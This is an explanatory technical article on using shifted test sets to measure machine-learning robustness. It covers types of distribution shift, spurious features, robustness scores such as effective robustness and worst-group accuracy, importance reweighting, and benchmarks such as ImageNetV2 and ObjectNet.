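# Shifted test sets as benchmarks of model robustness and feature sensitivity

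## What a shifted test set is and how a model is scored on it

A shifted test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers that researchers have deliberately made different from a machine-learning model's training data. For example, they might test an animal classifier trained on photographs by showing it drawings, or give a language model that solves school arithmetic the same problems with different names and numbers. Researchers use such sets to measure robustness, which is roughly how much of its accuracy a model keeps when the data change, and to find out which properties of the input affect the model's output. If accuracy falls sharply when only the backgrounds of the pictures change, the model's output depended partly on the backgrounds.

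### What an ordinary test score measures

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) describes the standard procedure for evaluators at the US Department of Defense. Developers adjust the model's parameters to fit a training set. They hold back part of the data, typically 10 to 20 percent, as a validation set for choosing between candidate models. An evaluator then measures the error on a test set that the developers never saw. This estimates the model's error over the whole distribution the test examples came from. Error on the training set is a poor guide to that because training directly minimises it and may do so by memorising the examples.

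The source distribution is the distribution that supplies both the training set and the ordinary test set. A score on the ordinary test set estimates performance only on this distribution. Even there, the estimate can be noisy if the test set is small, or biased in an unknown direction if the test set is unrepresentative. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces the noise but not the bias. A score of 99% on a million photographs, for example, measures performance precisely, but only on photographs like those.

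*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives two examples. A company developing self-driving cars used images from a game engine as extra training data for a roadside detector. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned the texture. A startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its healthy samples from university students. The students and the patients differed in age, hormone levels and diet, so a classifier could easily separate them without picking up any sign of the disease. It would also have scored nearly perfectly on a held-out test set from the same samples.

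### Covariate, label and concept shift

No test can cover every possible change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case: the pictures stay exactly as they were, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nothing in the pictures would reveal the change. Any claim about robustness therefore has to name the kind of change it concerns, and the usual classification starts from the joint distribution of the input $x$ and the correct label $y$, which factors in two ways:

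$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models in education, sorts shifts by the factor that changes. The everyday examples below come from the textbook.

Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A cat-and-dog classifier faces covariate shift when it is trained on photos and then given cartoons.

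Label shift is a change in $P(y)$, how common each label is, while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common but still cause the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, which means that the same input has a different correct label. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a translation system that is right in one region is wrong in another.

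*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same classification to large general-purpose models.

The distinction between covariate and concept shift is not always well defined. Under the source distribution, $P(y\mid x)$ is defined only for inputs that the distribution can produce. If the source contains only photographs, there is no source probability that a given cartoon shows a cat, so the probability under the shifted distribution has nothing to be compared with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that where source and shifted inputs do not overlap, the existing definition of concept shift is ill-defined and concept shift cannot be estimated from data. The paper proposes a modified definition. Benchmark builders mostly settle the matter by convention, for example by labeling a drawing of a cat as a cat.

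Shifted test sets keep the labelling rule fixed because an error counts against a model only if the right answers are about as clear as those on the source set. For this reason, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied natural shifts using only unmodified images whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. They also cite evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and on a later replication of its test set. Without such a check, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the new pictures are harder for everyone.

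### Choosing the shift, or choosing the behaviour

An evaluator can specify a test set without looking at the model, or can start from the model's behavior. A classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread, used in *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), can illustrate both approaches.

On the shift-first route, the evaluator picks a change in advance. For example, if the source photographs mostly show corgis outdoors and loaves in kitchens, the evaluator might collect 500 pictures of corgis on kitchen counters and loaves on lawns, label them, run the classifier and count the errors. The evaluator doesn't use the classifier to choose the pictures, so the same set can be used to compare any number of classifiers.

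On the behaviour-first route the evaluator fixes an output and looks for inputs that produce it. The output might be a confidence of 0.5 for corgi and 0.5 for bread, or full confidence in bread when the picture shows a corgi. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, call the inputs that share one specified confidence a prediction level set. For a classifier $f$ and a target confidence $\mathbf{p}$ it is

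$$L_{\mathbf p}=\{x : f(x)=\mathbf p\}$$

Most of a level set is useless for testing because its images are implausible. Nudging the pixels of an arbitrary image until the classifier is undecided usually produces something no camera would record. *Bayes-TrEx* therefore adds a data distribution $p(x)$ and samples from $p(x\mid f(x)=\mathbf p)$, so that an image has to be both ambiguous and plausible. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, state the same requirement for robustness tests generally. Any procedure that perturbs inputs induces a distribution of alternate test sets, and the test assumes that the members of those sets are at least moderately likely to occur.

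Booth and colleagues searched ordinary test sets of handwritten digits, clothing images and rendered scenes for ambiguous pictures. They found few ambiguous examples or confident errors, and traced most of those to wrong labels in the data.

The shift-first set estimates how often the classifier fails given the shift, while the behaviour-first set estimates how often a feature occurs given the behaviour. These conditional probabilities are easy to confuse. Suppose 80% of the ambiguous samples show a curled-up corgi, 1% of all pictures are ambiguous, and 20% of all pictures show a curled-up corgi. By Bayes' rule, only $0.8\times0.01/0.2=4\%$ of the pictures of curled-up corgis are ambiguous. The samples can therefore suggest what confuses the classifier, but they give a poor estimate of how often it gets confused.

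For the same reason, accuracy on a set of failures is uninformative for the model that produced them, because it is 0% by construction. Other models' accuracy depends on how much they resemble that model. ImageNet-A, for instance, consists of web images that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On Swag, a test of commonsense inference with the same kind of filtering, the best model scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert, but a new language model called BERT reached 86% two months later.

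The data distribution in *Bayes-TrEx* can differ from the classifier's training distribution, so an evaluator can combine the routes by first choosing a shift and then looking for a behaviour within it.

### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

Either kind of set can show that a model fails, but identifying which property of the input is responsible requires a definition of what it means for a property to matter. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) gives one. The notation $x\sim_\phi x'$ means that two inputs differ only in the feature $\phi$, and $F_t(x)$ is the model's logit for class $t$, which is its raw score before any conversion to a probability.

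A feature is task-relevant if changing it can change the correct label:

$$\exists (x,x'):\; x\sim_\phi x',\quad \mathrm{label}(x)\neq\mathrm{label}(x')$$

A feature is task-irrelevant if changing it never does:

$$\forall (x,x')\text{ with } x\sim_\phi x':\quad \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x')$$

A task-irrelevant feature is spurious if changing it nevertheless moves the model's output by more than a preset threshold $\tau$:

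$$\exists (x,x'):\; x\sim_\phi x',\quad |F_t(x')-F_t(x)|>\tau$$

Their running example is a classifier that decides whether a face wears glasses. The presence of glasses is task-relevant. Eyebrows, facial expression and sunlight are task-irrelevant, yet changing them lowered the classifier's confidence and on some faces reversed its answer, which makes them spurious. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a case outside vision, in which a neural network detected malware very well, but mainly from the grammar of the comments in the code, which malware authors had written badly or left out. Comments do not affect what a program does, so a malware author could presumably have evaded detection by writing them well.

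One pair of inputs is enough to prove a feature relevant, but irrelevance is a claim about all pairs. No experiment can establish it, so somebody has to judge it from an understanding of the task. Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model for this judgement. Once a feature is judged irrelevant, one pair is enough to make it spurious, so a feature that moves the output on a single odd face among ten thousand qualifies. The threshold $\tau$ applies to the change in output, not to error. A shift of two logits might reverse a borderline decision but leave a confident one intact. Logit scales also differ between models, so the same $\tau$ can be strict for one model and lax for another.

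"Differ only in $\phi$" is also an idealisation, because image generators rarely change one property in isolation. Adding glasses, for example, may slightly alter the nearby shading or the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues ignore these side effects and treat only the glasses as having changed.

A graded measure avoids some of the trouble with thresholds. Let $G$ be a generator that turns a list of coordinates $s$ into an image, and let $e_c$ pick out the coordinate that controls the feature. The output change per unit of the feature is then a finite difference:

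$$\alpha_c=\frac{F_t(G(s+\Delta e_c))-F_t(G(s))}{\Delta}$$

The same quotient works for anything an evaluator can increase or decrease, such as brightness or an applicant's number of recent loans. It is local because it describes one starting input and one step size, and a different $\Delta$ can give a different slope.

For a feature that is either present or absent, *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) proposes an average over inputs, which *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) writes as

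$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c,f)=\mathbb E[f(x\mid do(c=1))]-\mathbb E[f(x\mid do(c=0))]$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the feature rather than sorting existing inputs by whether they have it. Sorting would attribute an effect to any feature that merely tends to accompany the real cause. As a sanity check, the CaCE paper added a meaningless mark to a random half of its coloured digit images. The mark's effect should be zero and was measured at 0.003. The digit's effect was measured at 0.152, against a maximum of about 0.2.

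Averaging can also hide a feature's effect on individual inputs. A feature that raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the rest has an average effect of zero, so it is spurious by Chen and colleagues' definition.

### Scores

Suppose two hypothetical models are scored on a source test set and a shifted one. Model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, and model B's falls from 80% to 70%. Model A is more accurate on the shifted set, but model B loses fewer points, so which one is more robust depends on which of these measures is used.

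The obvious score is the accuracy drop, with $a_S$ for source accuracy and $a_T$ for shifted accuracy:

$$\text{drop}=a_S-a_T$$

A loses 15 points and B loses 10. The relative drop divides the loss by where the model started:

$$\text{relative drop}=1-\frac{a_T}{a_S}$$

which gives 16.7% for A and 12.5% for B. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises this ratio for its asymmetry. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −7, so when someone averages over many items a few improvements can swamp all the losses. And on an item that the model originally got wrong, with a score of 0, any improvement leaves the ratio undefined.

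In both scores, answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. If every shifted item is a variant of a source item, an evaluator can avoid this by counting the share of originally correct answers that turn wrong, as *StabilityBench* (2026) does for language models whose conversations contain misleading bait. Suppose model A was tested on 100 paired items and its correct answers fell from 90 to 75. It could have lost 15 correct answers and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 10. The relative drop is 16.7% in both cases, but the share of originally correct answers that turned wrong is 16.7% in the first and 27.8% in the second.

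These numbers are also hard to interpret without some idea of how large the shift was. Brown and colleagues recommend plotting a robustness curve of performance against distance from the source data, measured for example by the angle an image is rotated or by a statistical divergence between two datasets. A single shifted test set gives one point on that curve.

Worst-group accuracy looks inside the test set. The evaluator divides it into groups $g$, usually one for each combination of label and suspected spurious feature, and reports the lowest accuracy:

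$$a_{\text{worst}}=\min_g a_g$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, with most birds on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard model reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

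Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy on any test set that mixes the same groups in different proportions. If the proportions are $q_g$ and the model's accuracy on group $g$ is $a_g$, its overall accuracy is $\sum_g q_g a_g$, a weighted average that cannot be lower than the smallest $a_g$. The bound can fail if the mix of examples within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and the worst-group accuracy of one method that had done very well on the original data fell by about 34.7%.

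None of these scores takes account of what a model with a given source accuracy would normally achieve after the shift. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness for this purpose, in a study of 204 image models. The evaluator fits a line to the source and shifted accuracies of many ordinary models, after a logit transformation, $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the prediction $\beta$ and the score $\rho$ as

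$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b),\qquad \rho(f)=a_T(f)-\beta(a_S(f))$$

where expit undoes the logit and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fit. Say that other models give $w=0.77$ and $b=-0.53$. The line then predicts 76% for model A and 63% for model B. A third invented model, C, goes from 98% to 90%.

| Model | Source | Shifted | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Line predicts | Effective robustness (points) |
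|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 16.7% | 76% | −1 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 10 | 12.5% | 63% | +7 |
| C | 98% | 90% | 8 | 8.2% | 92% | −2 |

A has higher shifted accuracy than B but does worse on every other score. C has the highest shifted accuracy and the smallest drop, but it has the lowest effective robustness because models that accurate normally lose only 6 points. The accuracy drop alone is not an especially good guide to choosing among the three. C is the best one to deploy on the shifted data, while B is the one to study to learn which training method added robustness.

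A change to a model can raise its effective robustness, $\rho$, while lowering its accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second score, relative robustness, which is the changed model's shifted accuracy minus the original's, and they want both scores to be positive. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) adds a significance test, under which the model must lie more than one standard deviation of the residuals above the line and also beat the original on shifted data. If ordinary models scatter around the line by about 2 points, B's +7 is too large to be noise, unlike A's −1.

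How much the correction matters depends on how closely robustness follows accuracy, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), task performance explains 92.4% of the variance in robustness, measured as consistency of outputs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image models suffer smaller drops, and that their higher source accuracy accounts for the improvement. In time-series forecasting, however, *TS-Fault* (2026) ranked 21 models and found a correlation of −0.544 between rank on clean data and rank in robustness; the third most accurate model was the least robust. Some of this negative correlation may be an artefact, because *TS-Fault* measures robustness as relative degradation, and dividing by a small clean error makes any deterioration look large. Ranking by average error on the faulty data puts a different group of models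 at the bottom, but clean accuracy does not predict robustness on that ranking either. The line is an empirical regularity, so an evaluator has to check it for each task.

It also depends on which test set counts as the source. Shi and colleagues compared models that had trained on ImageNet with models that had trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using a replication of the ImageNet test set as the shifted data. With ImageNet as the source test set, the YFCC models appeared more robust. With a YFCC test set as the source, the ImageNet models did. Each group looked good when the source test set was foreign to it, because its source accuracy was then low and the line predicted little. Their remedy is to fit a plane to accuracies $x$ and $y$ on both source test sets:

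$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b)$$

In a similar comparison with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, 89 ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on one shifted set when CIFAR-10 was the only source in the fit. The average fell to 0.6 when the fit included both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This method requires a test set for every training distribution in the comparison, and an outside evaluator has no sure way to build one for a model whose developer has not disclosed the training data.

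## What theory says a score on shifted data can prove

Under covariate shift, an evaluator with a large labelled source test set can try to calculate a model's score on shifted data with a formula instead of collecting new data to measure it. The ways this formula fails show what a real shifted test set is needed for.

### Reweighting the source test set

Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the probability densities of an input under the source and shifted distributions. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss, a penalty that in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, derive the formula by multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$:

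$$\mathbb E_T[\ell]=\int p_T(x)\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p_S(x)\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb E_S[r(x)\,\ell],\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

The expected loss on shifted data is therefore the expected loss on source data with each example weighted by $r(x)$. The derivation uses the same $\mathbb E[\ell\mid x]$ for both distributions, so it assumes that the relation between input and label has not changed.

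Take an invented classifier that is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images. If 90% of the source images show daytime, its source accuracy is 91.5%. Now suppose that only half of the shifted images show daytime. Each day image gets a weight of $0.5/0.9=5/9$ and each night image a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$, so the predicted accuracy is

$$0.9\cdot\tfrac59\cdot0.95+0.1\cdot5\cdot0.60=77.5\%$$

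and nobody had to take a new photograph.

Reweighting source data to match the shifted data works only if every shifted input could also occur in the source. If the source has no night images, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

Even when the condition holds, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the estimate. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which is roughly how many examples drawn directly from the shifted distribution would give an equally precise answer:

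$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

A source set of 900 day images and 100 night images has an effective size of 360 when it is reweighted to match a test set that is half day and half night images. With 990 day images and 10 night images, the effective size falls to about 40, because the 10 night images carry half the total weight.

*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes weighting as generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of the shifted loss, but warns that it can perform badly on finite samples when the ratios vary a lot. One remedy is to cap the weights. Lowering the weight of the ten night images in the example from 50 to 10 would reduce their share of the total weight from a half to a sixth. The estimate would be steadier, but it would centre on 89% instead of 77.5%. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling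 covariate shift by model averaging*, treat the amount of correction as uncertain and average over models fitted with different amounts. This helps predict outcomes for the shifted population, but it can't supply the missing night images.

The problem gets worse as inputs become more complicated. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features never raises the limiting ratio of effective to actual sample size. For normal distributions, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give an exact formula for this ratio. Suppose an input has $d$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moves every feature's mean by half a standard deviation. Their formula then gives

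$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,e^{-d/4}$$

With one feature, 1,000 source examples are equivalent to about 780 target examples. With ten features, they are equivalent to about 80, and with fifty features, a million source examples are equivalent to fewer than four. If the shift instead doubles the variance of a feature, the ratio of equivalent target examples to source examples approaches zero as the sample grows, even though every input is still possible under both distributions.

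*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) puts the required sample size at about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. This requirement is much milder, only about 500 in the fifty-feature example, but it also grows exponentially with the number of features. Real images have thousands of pixels, but the pixels are far from independent, so the number of features that matter may be much smaller.

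A high effective sample size also doesn't prove that the estimate is good. If only 0.1% of source images show night and the evaluator draws 100 source images, the sample will contain no night images about nine times in ten. When that happens, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 100. Once the evaluator rescales the weights to sum to one, the estimated accuracy is about 95%, but the true accuracy is 77.5%. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove more generally that a model can be right on all inputs with modest weights and wrong on those with very large ones, in which case a small source sample will probably miss every input on which the model fails.

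### Splitting the accuracy drop

Suppose the evaluator then collects the half-and-half test set and finds that night accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%, because the correct labels of some night scenes have changed. Total accuracy is 72.5%, 19 points below the source accuracy. Reweighting predicted a drop of 14 points, so the other 5 must come from the changed relation between scenes and labels.

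Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write this split in terms of loss. In terms of accuracy, let $A_S(x)$ be the model's expected accuracy on input $x$ under the source relation and $A_T(x)$ its expected accuracy under the new one:

$$a_S-a_T=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[A_S]-\mathbb E_T[A_S]}_{\text{changed inputs: }14}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_T[A_S-A_T]}_{\text{changed relation: }5}$$

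The split depends on whether the evaluator measures the changed relation on the source inputs or the shifted ones. This example uses the shifted inputs, half of which show night. On the source inputs, the same 10-point fall in night accuracy would lower the overall score by only 1 point, and the changed inputs would account for the other 18 points of the drop. Another problem with measuring on the shifted inputs is that $A_S(x)$ is undefined for any input the source could not produce.

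Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. They define a shared distribution,

$$p_{\text{shared}}(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}$$

and split the drop into three parts:

$$a_S-a_T=\big(\mathbb E_S[A_S]-\mathbb E_{\text{shared}}[A_S]\big)+\mathbb E_{\text{shared}}[A_S-A_T]+\big(\mathbb E_{\text{shared}}[A_T]-\mathbb E_T[A_T]\big)$$

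The first part is large when the inputs common to both distributions are harder than the average source input. The second part is the effect of the changed relation. The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source. In the example, the shared distribution has 20.6% night inputs, and the three parts are 3.7, 2.1 and 13.2 points.

| Inputs on which the evaluator compares the relations | Night images | Changed inputs (points) | Changed relation (points) |
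|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared | 20.6% | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Shifted | 50% | 14.0 | 5.0 |

All three rows are correct, so a statement such as "a quarter of the drop is concept shift" means little unless the evaluator names the reference distribution.

To estimate the parts, Cai and colleagues pool the source and shifted inputs and train a second classifier to predict which set each input came from. With equal numbers from each set, they weight each source example by the predicted probability that it came from the shifted set, and each shifted example by the predicted probability that it came from the source. Examples that the second classifier cannot place get the most weight. The weights are probabilities before rescaling, so they can't grow without bound as $r(x)$ can.

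They tested the method on cases where they knew the cause of the drop in accuracy. In one, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, without education as an input. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1 point, to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. Retraining on West Virginia with education included raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under and evaluated on everyone. The method attributed 17.2 points to inputs that were rare or absent in training and almost nothing to a changed relation.

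The Maryland case also shows that whether a relation counts as changed depends on which inputs the model receives. If the inputs omit a cause and its distribution shifts, the result looks like concept shift, even if nothing about employment itself has changed. Such omissions may be common in tables of personal data, since Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, attribute most of the large drops in their tabular data mainly to a changed relation. If a benchmark's builders kept the labelling rule fixed, a large middle part is therefore a reason to check both the labels and the inputs.

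The same caution applies to the internal features of a network. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image model whose training pushed it towards features that look the same on old and new images. The part of the drop due to changed features shrank from 7.4 points in an ordinary model to 1.7, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total drop hardly changed.

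The method needs labels on the shifted set and some overlap between the two distributions. It applies only to scores that are averages over examples, so it can't be used for worst-group accuracy.

### Worst-case evaluation

An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. Singh and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital readmission whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop may be harmless, or it may come from a large drop for one kind of patient. They test whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

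Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask for the worst average loss over all subgroups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source. The evaluator chooses attributes $Z$, such as age or time of day, but does not have to list the groups in advance. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss given the attributes and $q_u$ is its $u$-quantile, the worst case is

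$$W_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}\,dt$$

In words, the evaluator ranks the population by expected loss and averages that loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$. In the day-and-night example before the labels changed, the worst 20% consists of all the night images, which are 10% of the source, and an equal number of day images. Its error rate is 22.5%, the same as on the half-and-half test set. The two rates match because a shifted distribution of $Z$ counts as a subgroup of share $\alpha$ whenever no weight $r$ exceeds $1/\alpha$, and the largest weight in that example was 5, or $1/0.2$.

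An evaluator can also fix the highest acceptable loss and look for the smallest $\alpha$ that meets it. If the highest acceptable error rate is 25%, the smallest $\alpha$ is 17.5%. Every subgroup at least that large has an error rate of 25% or less, but some smaller subgroups exceed 25%.

Li and colleagues tried this on four satellite-image models that were about 60% accurate on images from the same period as the training data. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, had the lowest worst-case loss. The CLIP model was more accurate than DenseNet IRM on images from 2016 to 2018 (56% versus 51%) and on images from Africa (38% versus 31%). Choosing between the two by worst-case loss would have given the better model without any later data, but four models on one dataset are weak evidence that this usually works.

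The guarantee assumes that only the mix of attributes changes, while the expected loss at each value of $Z$ stays the same, so it would not have covered the fall in night accuracy from 60% to 50%. It also depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. If $Z$ includes the whole input and its label, a "subgroup" can be a collection of the model's mistakes, and a model with an overall error rate of 8.5% can have a rate of 85% on the worst tenth of the examples.

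Small values of $\alpha$ also make estimation hard, because the error bounds that Li and colleagues prove grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports the same difficulty with real patient groups, where small samples and rare outcomes made the estimates imprecise. It also notes that the best achievable score differs between groups, so the lowest-scoring group is not necessarily the one the model serves worst.

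A broader guarantee covers every distribution within a set distance of the source, including those with a changed relation. One such distance is $D=\mathbb E_S[(r-1)^2]$, where $r$ is now the ratio for inputs and labels together. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show how to find the lowest probability that an event can have within such a distance. Applied to the event that the model is right, this gives

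$$a_{\min}=a_S-\sqrt{D\,a_S(1-a_S)}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The half-and-half shift with unchanged labels has $D=1.78$, which allows accuracy to fall to 54%. Its actual accuracy was 77.5%. The bound is so much lower because it has to allow for a shift that seeks out the model's errors, whether they occur by day or by night.

Cauchois and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the true shift is no larger than the assumed distance. They call choosing that distance a longstanding problem, and their own method for doing so is a heuristic. The distances they use are also infinite when the shifted data include anything with zero probability under the source distribution, so if the source contains only photographs, no finite distance covers a shift to drawings.

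*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* avoids this by measuring how far source inputs must move to match the shifted ones. Its bound is the source loss plus one constant times the covariate shift and another times the concept shift. The covariate shift's constant depends on how fast the model's output can change with its input, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a model whose output can jump after a tiny change in input. Certified robustness to small perturbations is a narrower guarantee that covers only the neighbourhood of a given input.

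### Why no finite test covers all shifts

If a model makes any mistakes, its accuracy is zero on shifted data that contains only the inputs it gets wrong. A model robust to all shifts would therefore never be wrong. No finite test can establish that, because a program that stores the answers to every test item and is wrong on everything else gets a perfect score.

Drawing the test items at random and keeping them secret defeats this program, but the score then supports only an approximate conclusion, and only about the distribution the items came from. If a model gets all 1,000 randomly drawn items right, its error rate on that distribution is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Another shift may consist entirely of the rare inputs it gets wrong.

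### The sampling error of a drop

For independent source and shifted test sets with $n_S$ and $n_T$ items, the variances of the two accuracies add up, so the standard error of the drop is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{independent}}=\sqrt{\frac{a_S(1-a_S)}{n_S}+\frac{a_T(1-a_T)}{n_T}}$$

With 1,000 images in each set, the 19-point drop from 91.5% to 72.5% has a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 22 points. A drop from 80% to 78% would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could easily be noise.

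If each shifted item is a variant of a source item, the evaluator can do better. Let $b$ be the share of pairs on which a right answer turns wrong and $c$ the share on which a wrong answer turns right. The drop is $b-c$, and with $n$ pairs

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the drop from 80% to 78% comes from 3% of answers changing from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.63 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. Independent sets would need about 8,400 items each to match this precision. Pairing helps because an item that is hard in its original form is usually hard in its variant too, so much of the chance variation in item difficulty cancels out. If 11% of answers changed from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, the drop would still be 2 points, but the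 standard error would be 1.4 points.

Both formulas treat the items, or the pairs, as independent. If a test has ten rewordings of each of 100 problems, its 1,000 pairs are not independent, because a model that fails on one rewording of a problem will often fail on the others. The evaluator should average within each problem, then compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

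## Real data collected again or split along a chosen line

Reweighting cannot supply inputs that the source distribution never produces, so evaluators eventually need different data. They can repeat the collection, either by the original procedure or under new conditions, or split an existing collection so that some places, styles or subgroups appear only in the test set. Both designs leave the images or records unaltered, which makes the shifts realistic but also means that many properties change at once.

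### Two ways to build the test set

Recht and colleagues made ImageNetV2 by collecting new photographs to repeat ImageNet's test set. They did not choose a shift, so any difference between the two sets came from the details of collection. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that all 78 of its ordinary models scored lower on the new photographs. The expected drop for one of the most accurate models of the time was 8.6 points. The drop doesn't identify any feature as its cause.

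ObjectNet's builders collected new images of everyday objects, deliberately varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. Of its classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's. A later reanalysis raised doubts about some of the labels, but Taori and colleagues report that the reanalysis still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

Splitting a dataset takes less work than collecting a new one because the labelled data already exist. Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, tests recognition of familiar objects in unfamiliar contexts. Researchers train a classifier on pictures from three camera locations and test it on 6,122 pictures from a fourth, with the same animal classes but different scenery and light. With other collections, they test on data from a hospital left out of training, or on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

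BREEDS, by Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, merges related ImageNet classes into broader ones. A model trains on some of the original classes within each broader class and is tested on the rest, so it might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize others. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so the cameras and photographic style should differ less between training and test sets than they would if the test images were newly collected. A split by hospital or location can change several things at once. If accuracy falls on images from a new wildlife camera, the cause could be the light, the vegetation, the camera angle or the mix of animals.

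### What 204 models showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used a robustness method (such as training on adversarial perturbations or specially altered images), and 30 trained on much more data, in some cases a billion Instagram pictures.

Seven of the conditions were natural shifts. Four used newly collected data: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and two sets of video frames. Two more reused the videos and scored each model on its worst frame among neighbours that a person would find nearly identical. The last was ImageNet-A, a set of web images that one network had misclassified.

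On the four sets of new data, a line fitted to the standard models predicted shifted accuracy very well from source accuracy. The share of variance it explained was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on the two video sets. The authors suspect that the last fit is looser because that set's categories match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps because the video sets are small.

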